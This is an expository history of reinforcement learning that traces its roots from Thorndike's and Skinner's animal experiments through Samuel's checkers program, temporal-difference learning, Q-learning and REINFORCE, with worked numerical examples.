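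A telephone line smears the pulses that carry data, and a modem uses an adaptive filter to sharpen them again. Robert Lucky of Bell Laboratories invented a method for adjusting the filter's weights in which the modem reads each pulse as +1 or −1, then treats its own reading as the desired output. Wrong readings push the weights the wrong way, so the method works only because the modem reads most pulses correctly from the start. The weights then improve on average, and the readings improve with them.

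A circuit that plays a card game as a beginner has no such head start, so it can't simply trust its own decisions. In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) used the results of games to train a circuit to play blackjack. After a win, the circuit adapted as though each decision it had made was the desired output, and after a loss, as though the opposite decision was. They call this "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher who supplies the answers.

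Suppose the total is 0.4, which the circuit converts to +1, meaning "take another card". After a win, the desired output is +1, so the error is 0.6. After a loss, the desired output is −1, so the error is −1.4. The Widrow–Hoff rule then raises the total for similar hands after a win and lowers it by more than twice as much after a loss.

The circuit came close to the optimal strategy that Edward Thorp had worked out for blackjack, although it started without the rules or the aim of the game. People had put the aim into the critic, which rewarded every decision in a winning game, including any bad ones. Such a method relies on good decisions being more common in games that end well. Widrow and colleagues also developed a mathematical model of this kind of learning. Its assumptions did not fit blackjack perfectly, but it predicted the speed of learning well.

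This study comes much closer to utility-to-go than the 1960 report. If the only reward is the game's final result, that result is the reward-to-go from every decision. The blackjack circuit trained on samples of this quantity but, unlike a value function, kept no estimate of it for each state.

### Minsky's reward button

More than twenty years before the blackjack study, Marvin Minsky built a machine that learned from reward. In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, Minsky recalls that he began the design in about 1949, from a theory of learning based on Skinner's work. He built it in the summer of 1951 with Dean Edmonds, another graduate student at Princeton. *The Scientist* calls it the stochastic neural-analog reinforcement calculator, or SNARC, and describes a network of 40 artificial neurons.

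Minsky explains the mechanism in an interview for Web of Stories. Each neuron had a knob, like a volume control, that set the probability from zero to one that a signal would get through. When a signal got through, a capacitor (a part that stores electric charge) kept a trace of it for a few seconds. A person watching the machine pressed a button when it did something they liked. A motor then drove a chain that ran to all 40 knobs, but a magnetic clutch connected the chain only to the knobs of neurons that still held a trace, so the reward changed only recently active neurons.

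Adaline's operator also changed a machine's behaviour by turning knobs, but had to know the right output for each pattern, while the person at Minsky's button only had to like what had happened. The button gave much less information than an error, which has a size and a direction and reaches zero when the output is right. A button press has no size and no equivalent of zero error, so further presses would keep turning the knobs until they reached the end of their range.

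Minsky's machine also bears on a second date in the history by Lambert and colleagues, who say the psychologists' word "reinforcement" was combined with modern methods in the 1960s. History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine* lists a report Minsky wrote at Harvard's psychological laboratories in January 1952, titled "A Neural-Analogue Calculator Based upon a Probability Model of Reinforcement". The 1960s date may still be right for Bellman's methods, which Minsky's machine did not use, but the word had been applied to learning machines eight years before Adaline.

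## The learning psychologist's view: consequences strengthen behaviour

Minsky took his theory of learning from Skinner, whose work built on Edward Thorndike's experiments with hungry cats in the 1890s. Psychologists in this tradition held that consequences select behaviour. An animal does many things, and it comes to do the ones that turn out well more often. In their view, it needs no idea of a goal or measure of its distance from one, so nothing in its head corresponds to the cart's target at 0 or Adaline's desired output.

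### Cats in boxes

Thorndike distrusted the anecdotes behind most claims about animal minds. He wrote in *Animal Intelligence* (1898) that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody reports it, but everyone hears about the one that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers. He wanted experiments that other people could repeat. He put a hungry cat in a box about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with food in sight outside. One simple act, such as pulling a wire loop or turning a button, opened the door. Thorndike timed the escape and then put the cat back in the box.

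Clark (2019), in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*, identifies several controls in this simple-looking design. None of the twelve cats had encountered the mechanisms before, and Thorndike kept them close to what he called "utter hunger". He also placed the loops and levers away from the widest gaps between the bars, because cats instinctively attack those gaps first.

Most cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until some movement happened to open the door. Cat 12 had 24 trials in a box with a loop at the front. Its first six escapes took an average of 64 seconds, and its last six took an average of 7. Thorndike proposed that the pleasure of success "stamped in" the impulse that had worked, while the useless impulses died out.

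The cat still needed 90 seconds for its third escape, which suggests that it had not understood the loop after its first. But not all the learning curves were gradual. In the easiest boxes, one success was almost enough to make the habit permanent.

One box had no mechanism. Thorndike opened it himself whenever the cat licked itself or, with other cats, scratched itself. The cats learned this too, although licking has no natural connection with doors. Over time the licks shrank, until some cats only turned their heads and moved their tongues once or twice. If Thorndike ignored one of these feeble licks, the cat did not immediately try again, although it would have if a latch had failed to open. He admitted he could not explain either fact.

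### The Law of Effect

Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) turned "stamping in" into a general law, the **Law of Effect**. When an animal responds to the same situation in different ways, the responses "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become "more firmly connected with the situation", other things being equal, so they are more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. More satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. Thorndike added a Law of Exercise, by which repetition alone strengthens a connection, and claimed that the two laws explained all learning.

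Timing was one of the things that had to be equal. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds. He thought a cat would learn fastest with the 1-second delay and would almost certainly never learn with the 500-second delay.

Thorndike also rejected the idea that needing a certain behaviour helps to produce it. In his account, a difficulty is only a stimulus, and relief only strengthens the connection that led to it. The psychologist Eliot Hearst explains that Thorndike's animals came to "feel like" making a particular response, without coming to expect anything.

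Later experiments provided evidence against this part of the theory. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving pellets, those that had been made ill pressed less than the others. Nothing had weakened their connection between lever and pressing, so they must have learned something about what pressing produced. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the pellets had been paired with illness, as Thorndike would have predicted. Thorndike's account may therefore fit habits better than new behaviour.

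Thorndike later gave up the idea that discomfort weakens behaviour as much as satisfaction strengthens it. In experiments he published in 1932, people guessed the meanings of unfamiliar words from a list and heard "Right" or "Wrong" after each guess. "Right" made them more likely to repeat a guess, but "Wrong" did little to stop them. He concluded that punishment works mostly by getting the learner to try something else, which may then succeed. Later researchers disputed his estimate of how often people would have repeated a guess that nobody commented on. But if he was even partly right, a single positive or negative number describes reward and punishment poorly, because they are not opposite amounts of the same thing.

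### Skinner's lever

B. F. Skinner kept the idea that consequences strengthen behaviour but dropped the reference to satisfaction. In the 1930s he built a chamber in which a rat could press a lever to receive a food pellet. He called such behaviour **operant** because it operates on the surroundings. **Operant conditioning** is the process by which the consequences of a behaviour change how often it occurs.

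Thorndike had to return the cat to the box after every escape, so he measured the time each trial took. Skinner's rat could press the lever again straight away, so Skinner measured how fast it pressed. Each press moved a pen up one notch on a steadily turning roll of paper, so a steeper line meant faster pressing.

The apparatus could also deliver food according to any rule. Such a rule is called a schedule of reinforcement. Charles Ferster and Skinner published a large collection of the resulting patterns of behaviour in 1957, mostly from pigeons pecking a disc.

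| Schedule | When food comes (example) | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After every 20th response | A pause after food, then a fast run |
| Variable ratio | After 20 responses on average | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | For the first response after one minute | Slow at first, faster as the minute ends |
| Variable interval | For the first response after a wait that averages one minute | Moderate and steady |

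Extra responses earn more food on ratio schedules but little more on interval schedules. An animal that responds 60 times a minute earns about three pellets a minute on the variable-ratio schedule, while one that responds ten times a minute earns one every two minutes. On the variable-interval schedule, both earn a little under one a minute. Animals that receive food for only some responses also keep responding longer after the food stops than animals that receive it for every response.

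Consequences can only strengthen something the animal already does. In 1943, Skinner and two colleagues wanted a pigeon to knock a wooden ball with its beak. They waited to reward the first swipe, but none came. So they gave the bird food for anything remotely similar, at first just for looking at the ball, and then only for closer matches. Within minutes it was knocking the ball around the box. Skinner called the method **shaping** by successive approximation.

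The cart shows why shaping saves time. Suppose a learner starts the cart at 10 and pushes it twice, each time by a random whole number between −10 and 10. Of the 441 possible pairs of pushes, only 11 leave the cart exactly at 0, but 121 leave it within 5 of 0. A trainer who starts by rewarding any finish within 5 can give a reward eleven times as often and tighten the standard later, and only the trainer needs to know the goal.

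### Satisfier, reinforcement, reward

Thorndike called the good consequences "satisfiers" and the bad ones "annoyers". He also wrote of "rewarding" and "punishing" an animal, but he used these as ordinary words for what a trainer does. When he needed precision, he defined satisfaction and discomfort instead.

The 1927 translation of lectures by Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who taught dogs to salivate at a signal, did much to make the word "reinforcement" common in English. (According to Hearst, Pavlov credited Thorndike with starting objective research on animal learning a few years before him.) For Pavlov, reinforcement meant following the signal with food, whatever the dog did. Skinner used the word for the consequences of an action and preferred it to "reward", later remarking that one rewards people but reinforces behaviour. Other animal psychologists used "reward" freely, and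 Hugh Blodgett's 1929 study of rats in mazes has the word in its title.

Lambert is therefore right that the idea behind the computing term came from this literature, but only partly right that the word did. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, wrote in 1950 of the punishments and rewards that people associate with teaching. Howard's 1960 book used "reward" for a number received at each step of a process and added to a total, which is the closest to the modern usage. In Skinner's laboratory, the pellet was an event, and the number recorded was the rate of pressing, a measure of the rat's behaviour.

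### Is the law circular?

A critic can ask how we know that a pellet is a reinforcer. If the only evidence is that the rat presses more, then "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" just means that whatever strengthens behaviour strengthens it, and no experiment could prove the claim wrong.

Thorndike offered a partial answer by defining a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. An observer can check this without waiting to see what the animal learns. Defining the state by its usefulness would not have worked, since drunkenness satisfies many people and does them no good. But if the animal has learned how to reach the state, Thorndike's test comes close to assuming the law of effect.

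The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave a better reply in a 1950 paper on the circularity of the law. He kept the definition and added a claim that could be false. He claimed that if pellets strengthen a rat's lever pressing, they will also strengthen other responses the rat can learn, such as pulling a chain or turning left in a maze. He called such reinforcers "trans-situational". His weak version of the law is that all reinforcers are trans-situational. His strong version is that every learned increase in the strength of a response depends on a trans-situational reinforcer. The strong version is much bolder, because a single clear case of learning without a reinforcer would refute it.

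The reply removes the circularity, but whether something works as a reinforcer depends more on the situation than a simple list would suggest. In 1962, David Premack reported that thirsty rats would run in a wheel to get water, and that rats with plenty of water and no access to the wheel would drink for a chance to run. Any list of reinforcers therefore has to specify what the animal has recently gone without. The shrinking licks that Thorndike observed suggest that a reinforcer's effect also depends on the response it follows.

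The problem of discovering what reinforces behaviour hardly arises for a computer program, because its programmer writes the rule by which a higher number strengthens an action.

### Learning from surprise

Pairing a signal with an outcome is not always enough for an animal to learn the connection. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock. He then presented the noise and a light together, again before a shock. When he tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it. The noise had already predicted the shock, so the light added no information.

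Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a formula for such results in 1972. It gives each signal an associative strength V, which measures how strongly the animal has learned to connect that signal with the outcome. After a trial, every signal that was present changes by

change in V = αβ(λ − total V of all signals present)

Here α depends on how noticeable the signal is, and β depends on the outcome. The most strength that the outcome can support is λ, which is zero if the outcome doesn't occur. The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between what happened and what the signals together predicted.

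Let λ be 100 and αβ be 0.2 for both signals. The noise already has a strength of 80 and the light has 0. On the first trial with both signals, the surprise is 100 − 80 = 20, so each gains 0.2 × 20 = 4. The noise rises to 84 and the light to 4. If the light had been presented alone, it would have gained 0.2 × 100 = 20. More trials bring the strengths towards 90 and 10, where the surprise disappears and learning stops.

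This has the same form as the Widrow–Hoff rule, new aⱼ = aⱼ + 2k e sⱼ. The strengths V correspond to the gains aⱼ, λ to the desired output, the surprise to the error e, and αβ to the step size 2k. The input sⱼ is 1 when a signal is present and 0 when it is absent, whereas Adaline's inputs were +1 or −1. Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, called the two equations "essentially identical". They considered the match fortuitous, since Widrow and Hoff wanted an algorithm, while Rescorla and Wagner wanted a compact summary of animal experiments. However, Dawson (2008) found that the perceptron, a circuit closely related to Adaline, can make different predictions from the Rescorla–Wagner rule in some conditioning experiments, even though the two are formally equivalent.

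But the rule is about prediction. Kamin's rats received the shock whatever they did, just as Adaline received its desired output whatever its actual output. So the closest mathematical match between animal learning and adaptive circuits leaves out the Law of Effect, which is about an animal's actions and their consequences.

Comparing an outcome with an expectation does help decide whether a learner that receives only negative numbers has received a reward. The cart's runs scored −160, −200 and −300. For a learner that expected −200, run A is 40 better than expected and run C is 100 worse, so run A should strengthen the pushes that led to it. If every negative number counted as discomfort, all three runs should weaken the pushes that led to them. Barto and Sutton considered a similar correction, measuring reinforcement relative to its average, to keep their artificial neurons from changing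 almost always in the same direction.

### Pleasure, pain and matchboxes

In 1948, three years before Minsky built his machine, Turing proposed one that learned from pleasure and pain. Barto (2019) quotes the design in *Reinforcement Learning*. When the machine reached a configuration for which it had no instruction, it chose an action at random and recorded the choice tentatively. A single pain signal cancelled all the tentative entries, and a single pleasure signal made them all permanent. Unlike Thorndike's law, this scheme did not strengthen or weaken actions by degrees.

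Donald Michie, another British researcher, built a player of noughts and crosses out of matchboxes in 1961. The online history *reinforcement learning* puts the number of boxes at 304, each for one position on the board. Coloured beads in a box stood for the possible moves. The operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and played that move. The opening box started with four beads for each move, and the boxes for the machine's second, third and fourth moves started with three, two and one. After a win, the operator put back each drawn bead and added three more of its colour. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead instead of three, and after a loss, left the drawn beads out.

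There are only three distinct opening moves (centre, corner and edge), and each starts with four of 12 beads, a 33 per cent chance of being chosen. If the machine opens in the centre and wins, that move then has seven of 15 beads, or 47 per cent. If it loses, the move has three of 11, or 27 per cent. A loss has a much larger effect at the end of the game, where removing the only bead of a colour rules the move out. This makes sense because the last moves usually have more to do with the result. Nothing in the boxes represents three in a row, so the operator has to know who has won.

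Michie and Chambers applied a similar idea to a control problem in 1968. Their program, BOXES, had to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right at full force. As Barto and Sutton describe it, the program divided the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation into 162 combinations. Its only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had run off the track. For each combination, it kept estimates of how long it would go without a failure after pushing left and after pushing right, and it chose the push with the longer estimate. If every step without a failure counts as a reward of 1, each estimate is a reward-to-go.

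Control engineers had by then adopted the psychologists' vocabulary. M. D. Waltz and K. S. Fu put "reinforcement learning" in the title of a 1965 paper on control, four years after Minsky had used the phrase in an article on artificial intelligence. Their controller divided its measurements into "control situations" and learned which action to choose in each by raising the probability of actions that had worked. It needed the order of the machine (roughly, the number of state variables) but not the equations that optimal control requires. The paper is good evidence that reinforcement and modern methods met in the 1960s, as Lambert and colleagues say, at least within control engineering.

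### Klopf and the wrong kind of error

Harry Klopf, a scientist with the US Air Force, proposed in a 1972 report, *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, that individual brain cells seek something like pleasure. In Barto and Sutton's summary, the connections that were active just before a neuron fires become eligible for change. The eligible excitatory connections get stronger if more excitation follows, and the eligible inhibitory ones get stronger if inhibition follows. The neuron comes to fire in situations where firing has been followed by excitation. The capacitors in Minsky's earlier machine similarly marked which connections a reward should change.

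Klopf thought that organisms try to make some quantity as large as possible, which he called heterostasis. He was arguing mainly against homeostasis, the idea that living things act to keep certain quantities within limits, as a thermostat stops heating once the room is warm enough. The difference resembles that between a cost with a target of zero and a reward with no upper limit. In simulations of heterostasis, Barto and Sutton found that a slight chance excess of excitation strengthened the connections that produced it, which raised the excitation further, until the artificial neuron was useless. They had more success when they used changes in excitation as the reinforcement.

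More than one person contributed to the argument, now associated with Klopf, that error correction had displaced trial-and-error learning. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton credits Klopf with seeing that machine learning had turned into pattern recognition and lost the idea of an agent that learns. Barto says the Massachusetts group discovered the confusion between the two kinds of learning in the late 1970s, when the Air Force paid it to assess Klopf's theory.

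Barto traces the confusion to the word "error". Adaline's error depended on a known right output, but a trial-and-error learner needs only an evaluation. The evaluation need not identify the right output, just as a film critic can dislike a film without knowing how to improve it.

Barto's clearest example is Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who in 1954 simulated a network that learned from reward, then a year later published a second paper solely on classifying patterns. He also criticises Widrow and Hoff for describing their "boss" as working by trial and error. The criticism is a little harsh, because the original boss did experiment with settings. But it judged them by how far they were from a right answer, which a cat in a puzzle box does not have.

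## How reinforcement learning joined control theory to animal learning

A trial-and-error learner often has to wait for its evaluation. The blackjack circuit got one result per game, then gave every decision in that game the same credit or blame. It is difficult to divide credit for a late result among earlier decisions, and Marvin Minsky called this the credit assignment problem. One way to address it is to learn to forecast the result. A decision that leads to a better forecast result can then be credited before the game ends. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a program that revised its forecasts during play.

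### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how freely the pieces could move. The program then worked backward from these scores, assuming that it would pick the highest and its opponent the lowest. This gave the current position a "backed-up" score, much as Bellman's method gives a cost-to-go, but over a few moves instead of the whole game.

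The program learned by comparing the score it had given its previous position with the backed-up score of the current one. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so the features that had raised it should have had more weight. The program could thus use a later forecast to correct an earlier one without anyone supplying the right score.

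During practice, a version called Alpha changed its weights after each move and played against Beta, which kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, but its weights fluctuated, partly because bad play by the opponent misled it. In a second series of 28 games, played after several repairs, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during part of the second. He concluded that eight or ten hours of play were enough for a computer to learn to beat the person who programmed it. A sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that the program still could not outplay the masters.

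As Samuel noticed in a footnote, a score that only has to agree with later scores can do so without measuring anything useful. It could count the squares on the board, and because that count never changes, delta would always be zero. He prevented this by including a term for the advantage in pieces, which the program could not alter. He also fixed the term's sign, because with the opposite sign the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. The fixed term thus defined the task whose outcome the learned weights helped to predict.

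The program also reduced each score slightly for every move the score passed back through, as a discount factor does. Without this reduction, a program with two kings against one would score every path to a win equally and have no basis for choosing the shortest.

But Samuel did not present his program as learning from reward. He associated a "reward-and-punishment routine" with randomly connected networks, a rival approach he considered less efficient than his own. He also seems not to have known of Bellman's work. Barto found no reference by either man to the other, and suspects this is because early AI and control engineering had too little contact.

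### An actor and a critic

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) again combined the idea with trial-and-error learning in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Their control problem was the one Michie and Chambers had given to BOXES, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Barto and his colleagues used two artificial neurons, one that chose the pushes and one that learned to predict failure. Researchers now call these the **actor** and the **critic**.

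The task itself supplied a signal of −1 when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, and 0 at every other moment. The critic turned this into a signal at every step. Leaving out the discount factor, the signal that trained the actor was

internal reward = reward received + new forecast − old forecast

Suppose the critic forecasts −0.8 when the pole leans badly and −0.2 when it is nearly upright. A push that takes the pole from the first state to the second earns an internal reward of 0 − 0.2 + 0.8 = +0.6, although the task never gives a reward above 0. If the pole falls instead, the new forecast is 0 and the internal reward is −1 + 0 + 0.8 = −0.2. The last push receives only a small penalty because the critic had already forecast most of the cost of falling. The earlier pushes that let the pole lean received the rest as the forecast worsened.

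In simulation, the pair learned to keep the pole up for far longer than BOXES did. Barto told Communications of the ACM that the critic's method rests on animal learning theory, "where predictors of reward act as reward themselves". For example, a click that regularly comes before food can itself strengthen a rat's behaviour.

### Learning from the next prediction

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, separated the critic's rule from the actor and derived it from the Widrow–Hoff rule. His example is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Say the forecasts are 50 per cent on Wednesday, 75 on Thursday and 60 on Friday, and then it rains, which counts as 100. The Widrow–Hoff rule waits until Saturday and corrects Wednesday's forecast for an error of 50. But that error is the sum of the changes along the way, 25 − 15 + 40,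 so the forecaster could work out the correction in daily instalments. With Pₜ for the forecast at step t, Pₘ for the last forecast and z for the outcome,

z − Pₜ = (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) + (Pₜ₊₂ − Pₜ₊₁) + … + (z − Pₘ)

Sutton proved that when forecasts are weighted sums of their inputs and the weights change only at the end of each sequence, the corrections computed at each step add up to exactly the Widrow–Hoff correction. Computing the correction in steps saves memory because the learner doesn't have to store every forecast until the outcome arrives.

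He then gave up the exact match. In his family of rules, a change in the forecast corrects the latest forecast fully and older ones less, by a factor λ for each step back. Setting λ to 1 gives back the Widrow–Hoff rule. Setting it to 0 corrects only the latest forecast:

new w = w + α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) xₜ

Here w stands for the weights, α for the step size and xₜ for the inputs. The Widrow–Hoff rule is the same except that it has z in place of Pₜ₊₁. This is **temporal-difference (TD) learning**. To predict costs that add up, the learner includes the cost of the step. With a separate estimate V(x) for each state and no discounting, the rule becomes

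new V(x) = V(x) + α [c + V(x′) − V(x)]

The term in brackets is the TD error. When every V is correct for the policy in use, this error averages zero, which is the condition the Bellman equation states for that policy. Bellman's method requires the probability of every possible next state, while the TD rule uses only the next state that occurs.

In the cart example, a learner applies the rule while watching run A repeatedly, with pushes of −6 and −2. The cost of a step is 100 + 36 = 136 at position 10 and 16 + 4 = 20 at position 4. The run ends at position 2 with a cost of 4. All estimates start at zero and the step size is 0.5. The last column shows V(10) if the learner instead waits for the end of each run and moves V(10) halfway towards the total cost of 160, as the Widrow–Hoff rule would.

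| Pass | V(10) | V(4) | V(2) | V(10) from full totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 10 | 2 | 80 |
| 2 | 107 | 16 | 3 | 120 |
| 3 | 129.5 | 19.5 | 3.5 | 140 |
| Correct | 160 | 24 | 4 | 160 |

On the third pass, for instance, V(10) becomes 107 + 0.5 × (136 + 16 − 107) = 129.5. After ten passes it is 159.4. The learner never uses the formula that a push of u moves the cart by u. It only observes positions and costs. (Strictly, the state also includes the number of pushes left, but in this run each position occurs only once.)

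The TD estimates are slower here. The cart has no randomness, so the full total is exactly the right target, while TD needs several passes to carry the later costs back to the start. TD has the advantage when luck affects the outcome. Sutton imagines a board position that has led to a loss nine times in ten. A player reaches it from an unfamiliar position and then wins anyway. The Widrow–Hoff rule associates the unfamiliar position with winning, while the TD rule associates it with the bad position that followed, which is the better guess.

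He tested this with a random walk along seven positions, starting in the middle and moving left or right with equal chance until it reached an end. The learner had to predict the chance of finishing on the right from each of the five inner positions. Sutton made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner trained repeatedly on the same ten walks until its predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest average error and the Widrow–Hoff rule the largest. When it trained on them only once, the Widrow–Hoff rule again had the largest error, but the best λ was about 0.3, because the rule with λ = 0 is slow to pass information back to earlier positions.

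This can happen even though the Widrow–Hoff rule gives the smallest squared error on the training data, because the rule also fits the chance variation in those ten walks. Sutton proved that TD with λ = 0, trained repeatedly on the same data, converges to the predictions that would be correct if the frequencies of moves in the data were the true probabilities.

Both the advantage and the proof depend on the state containing everything relevant. If the bad position always led to a win when a player reached it from the unfamiliar one, TD would misjudge the unfamiliar position. Sutton gives this example and says it causes more difficulty for TD than for the older method.

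### Watkins and an out-of-date library

*Reinforcement Learning: some history* is Christopher Watkins's account of how he connected this work to Bellman's. In 1987, when he was a researcher at Philips in England, he got bored during a talk at a workshop in California and asked the speaker an irrelevant question about animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers, including the one on pole-balancing, which Watkins read again and again on the flight home. The algorithm worked, but he compares it to "a new small island" in the sea because he could see no connection between it and any existing theory.

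Watkins looked for the missing theory in the company library, which was "luckily" small and a little out of date, and found *Applied Dynamic Programming*, a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. In the book, the whole decision process is known in advance. Watkins asked what an animal could learn if it were inside such a process and saw only one state at a time. He gave his answer, which included **Q-learning**, in his 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*.

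A value function alone doesn't tell the cart which push to choose, because the learner would also have to know where each push leads. Q-learning stores a number for each pair of state and action. Q(x, u) is the expected reward-to-go from taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the learner updates one entry:

new Q(x, u) = Q(x, u) + β [r + γ max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, u)]

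Here r is the reward, β is the step size, and the maximum is over every action b available in the next state. Q-learning can learn about the optimal policy while following a worse one. Suppose the cart's learner has already learned that the best push from position 4 earns −24 from there on. It pushes from 10 to 4, which earns −136, and then doesn't push, as an experiment. The complete run earns −168, but Q-learning moves its estimate for the first push towards −136 − 24 = −160, because it uses the value of the best second push instead of the result of not pushing.

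Others had seen a connection before Watkins. In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins credit Paul Werbos with suggesting such algorithms in the context of dynamic programming in 1977, and they list a related adaptive controller that Ian Witten published the same year. The pole-balancer came from neither of them. Its critic grew out of models of conditioning, and Barto recalls the link to dynamic programming as the most surprising connection of all. Lambert and colleagues are therefore only partly right that RLHF took its optimisation methods from control theory. Control theorists had the equation first, but people working on animal learning arrived at this learning rule by another route and found the equation afterwards.

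In 1992, Sutton and colleagues argued to control engineers that reinforcement learning is "direct adaptive optimal control". An adaptive controller adjusts itself to a machine that its designer doesn't fully know. An indirect method estimates a model from data and recomputes the policy from that model, which takes a lot of computation when the problem is non-linear. Q-learning is direct because it improves its estimates of Q without a model. The description fits because the correct Q satisfies a form of the Bellman equation. But the description covers only the search for a policy and takes the reward as given. Without a model, the learner also has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, while an engineer with a good model could rule them out by calculation.

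### What the proofs require

Sutton proved that TD with λ = 0 converges under fairly narrow conditions. He assumed that the policy stays fixed, each next state depends only on the present one, and every run eventually ends. He also assumed that the predictions are weighted sums of linearly independent inputs, so that any combination of predictions is possible, and that each learning update is small. Under these conditions the average prediction converges to the correct value, but individual predictions keep fluctuating with the random outcomes of recent runs.

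Q-learning guarantees that the estimates themselves converge to the correct values with probability one. The main condition, according to Sutton and colleagues, is that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. They call this condition weak because any method that can solve the problem would have to meet it. The step size must also shrink at a suitable rate. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this requirement, since their sum grows without limit while the sum of their squares does not. The cart could use a constant step size of 0.5 only because the same push always had the same result. Watkins acknowledges that the proof in his thesis did not establish this guarantee. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out the gap, and the two published a corrected proof in 1992.

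Trying everything is easy for the whole-number cart, whose ten pushes need a table of 4,410 entries, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. There a learner must generalise from the positions it has seen, usually with a neural network. Sutton and colleagues write that nobody knew how far the guarantees extended to such learners, even those using simple weighted sums. In 1995 Leemon Baird published examples in which Q-learning with weighted sums makes its estimates grow without limit. But two years later John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that TD prediction with weighted sums converges if the learner samples states as often as its policy visits them.

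Practice was already ahead of the theory. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which combined TD learning with a neural network, played nearly as well as the world's best backgammon players after more than a million games against itself. Barto estimates that a single sweep of conventional dynamic programming through all the positions would have taken more than 1,000 years on the fastest computers of the day. TD-Gammon succeeded partly because it concentrated on positions that occur in play, which is also why it didn't meet the theory's condition of trying everything.

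### REINFORCE and the Law of Effect

Q-learning doesn't strengthen behaviour directly. A reward changes an estimate, and the learner's behaviour changes only if the estimates for different actions come out in a new order. Ronald Williams published a rule in 1992 that is much closer to Thorndike. It adjusts the probabilities of the actions themselves, without estimating their values. For a parameter w of the policy, **REINFORCE** makes the change

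new w = w + α (r − b) × ∂ ln p(u | x) / ∂w

Here p(u | x) is the probability that the policy picks action u in state x. The last factor is the slope of its logarithm, and following it upward makes the action just taken more likely. The baseline b is a reference level for the reward r. The action becomes more likely if r is above b and less likely if r is below b.

Suppose a learner chooses between two runs of the cart, A with a reward of −160 and B with a reward of −200. One parameter, w, sets the chance of choosing A at 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ). When w is 0, this chance is 50 per cent, and the slope is +0.5 after run A and −0.5 after run B. In this example, α is 0.01.

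| Baseline | Change in w after A | Change in w after B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −180 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0 | −0.8 | +1.0 | +0.1 |

With a baseline of −180, trying either run raises the chance of A to about 52.5 per cent. With a baseline of 0, every reward counts as a punishment. A single try of A, the better run, cuts the chance of A to 31 per cent, while a try of B raises it to 73 per cent. The average change is the same with either baseline, because B is punished harder. Williams proved that, in general, the average change follows the slope of the expected reward, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken. A good baseline reduces the noise around that average. An actor–critic method replaces REINFORCE's r − b with the TD error.

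Much of this restates the Law of Effect in symbols, including the idea that a larger reward produces a larger change. But Thorndike's law has no counterpart to the slope. If run A has a 10 per cent chance, its slope is 0.9, and if it has a 90 per cent chance, its slope is 0.1, so the same result moves w nine times as far when the action was unlikely. Without this correction, an action could gain just because the learner tried it often. REINFORCE also treats reward and punishment as exact opposites, an idea that Thorndike gave up in 1932. When a reward comes only at the end of a long sequence, the basic rule gives every action in it the same r − b, while Thorndike expected the effect to fade with delay.

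REINFORCE has the form of a law about behaviour, like those in the study of animal learning, and Williams proved that it moves towards higher expected reward. Q-learning follows Bellman's recursion from control theory and needs a separate step to choose actions from its estimates.

### Evolved reward and learned value

In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) places the critic inside the animal and warns against picturing the actor as the whole animal and the critic as something outside it. He divides the critic into two parts. A fixed part, wired in by evolution, supplies primary reinforcement, such as the effect of food. An adaptive part learns which sights and sounds predict that reinforcement. If a click stops predicting food, it loses its value, but food remains rewarding to a hungry rat. Barto, Sutton and Watkins had already matched the reward to primary reinforcers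 and the value function to secondary ones.

This leaves open where the primary reward comes from, a question Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto address in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They keep the comparison between reward and evolved primary reward, and between value and learned secondary reward, and add a third quantity, fitness. Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, but an animal never receives its number of descendants as a signal. Singh, Lewis and Barto define the optimal reward function, for a given measure of fitness and a range of environments, as the one that leads a learning agent to the highest average fitness.

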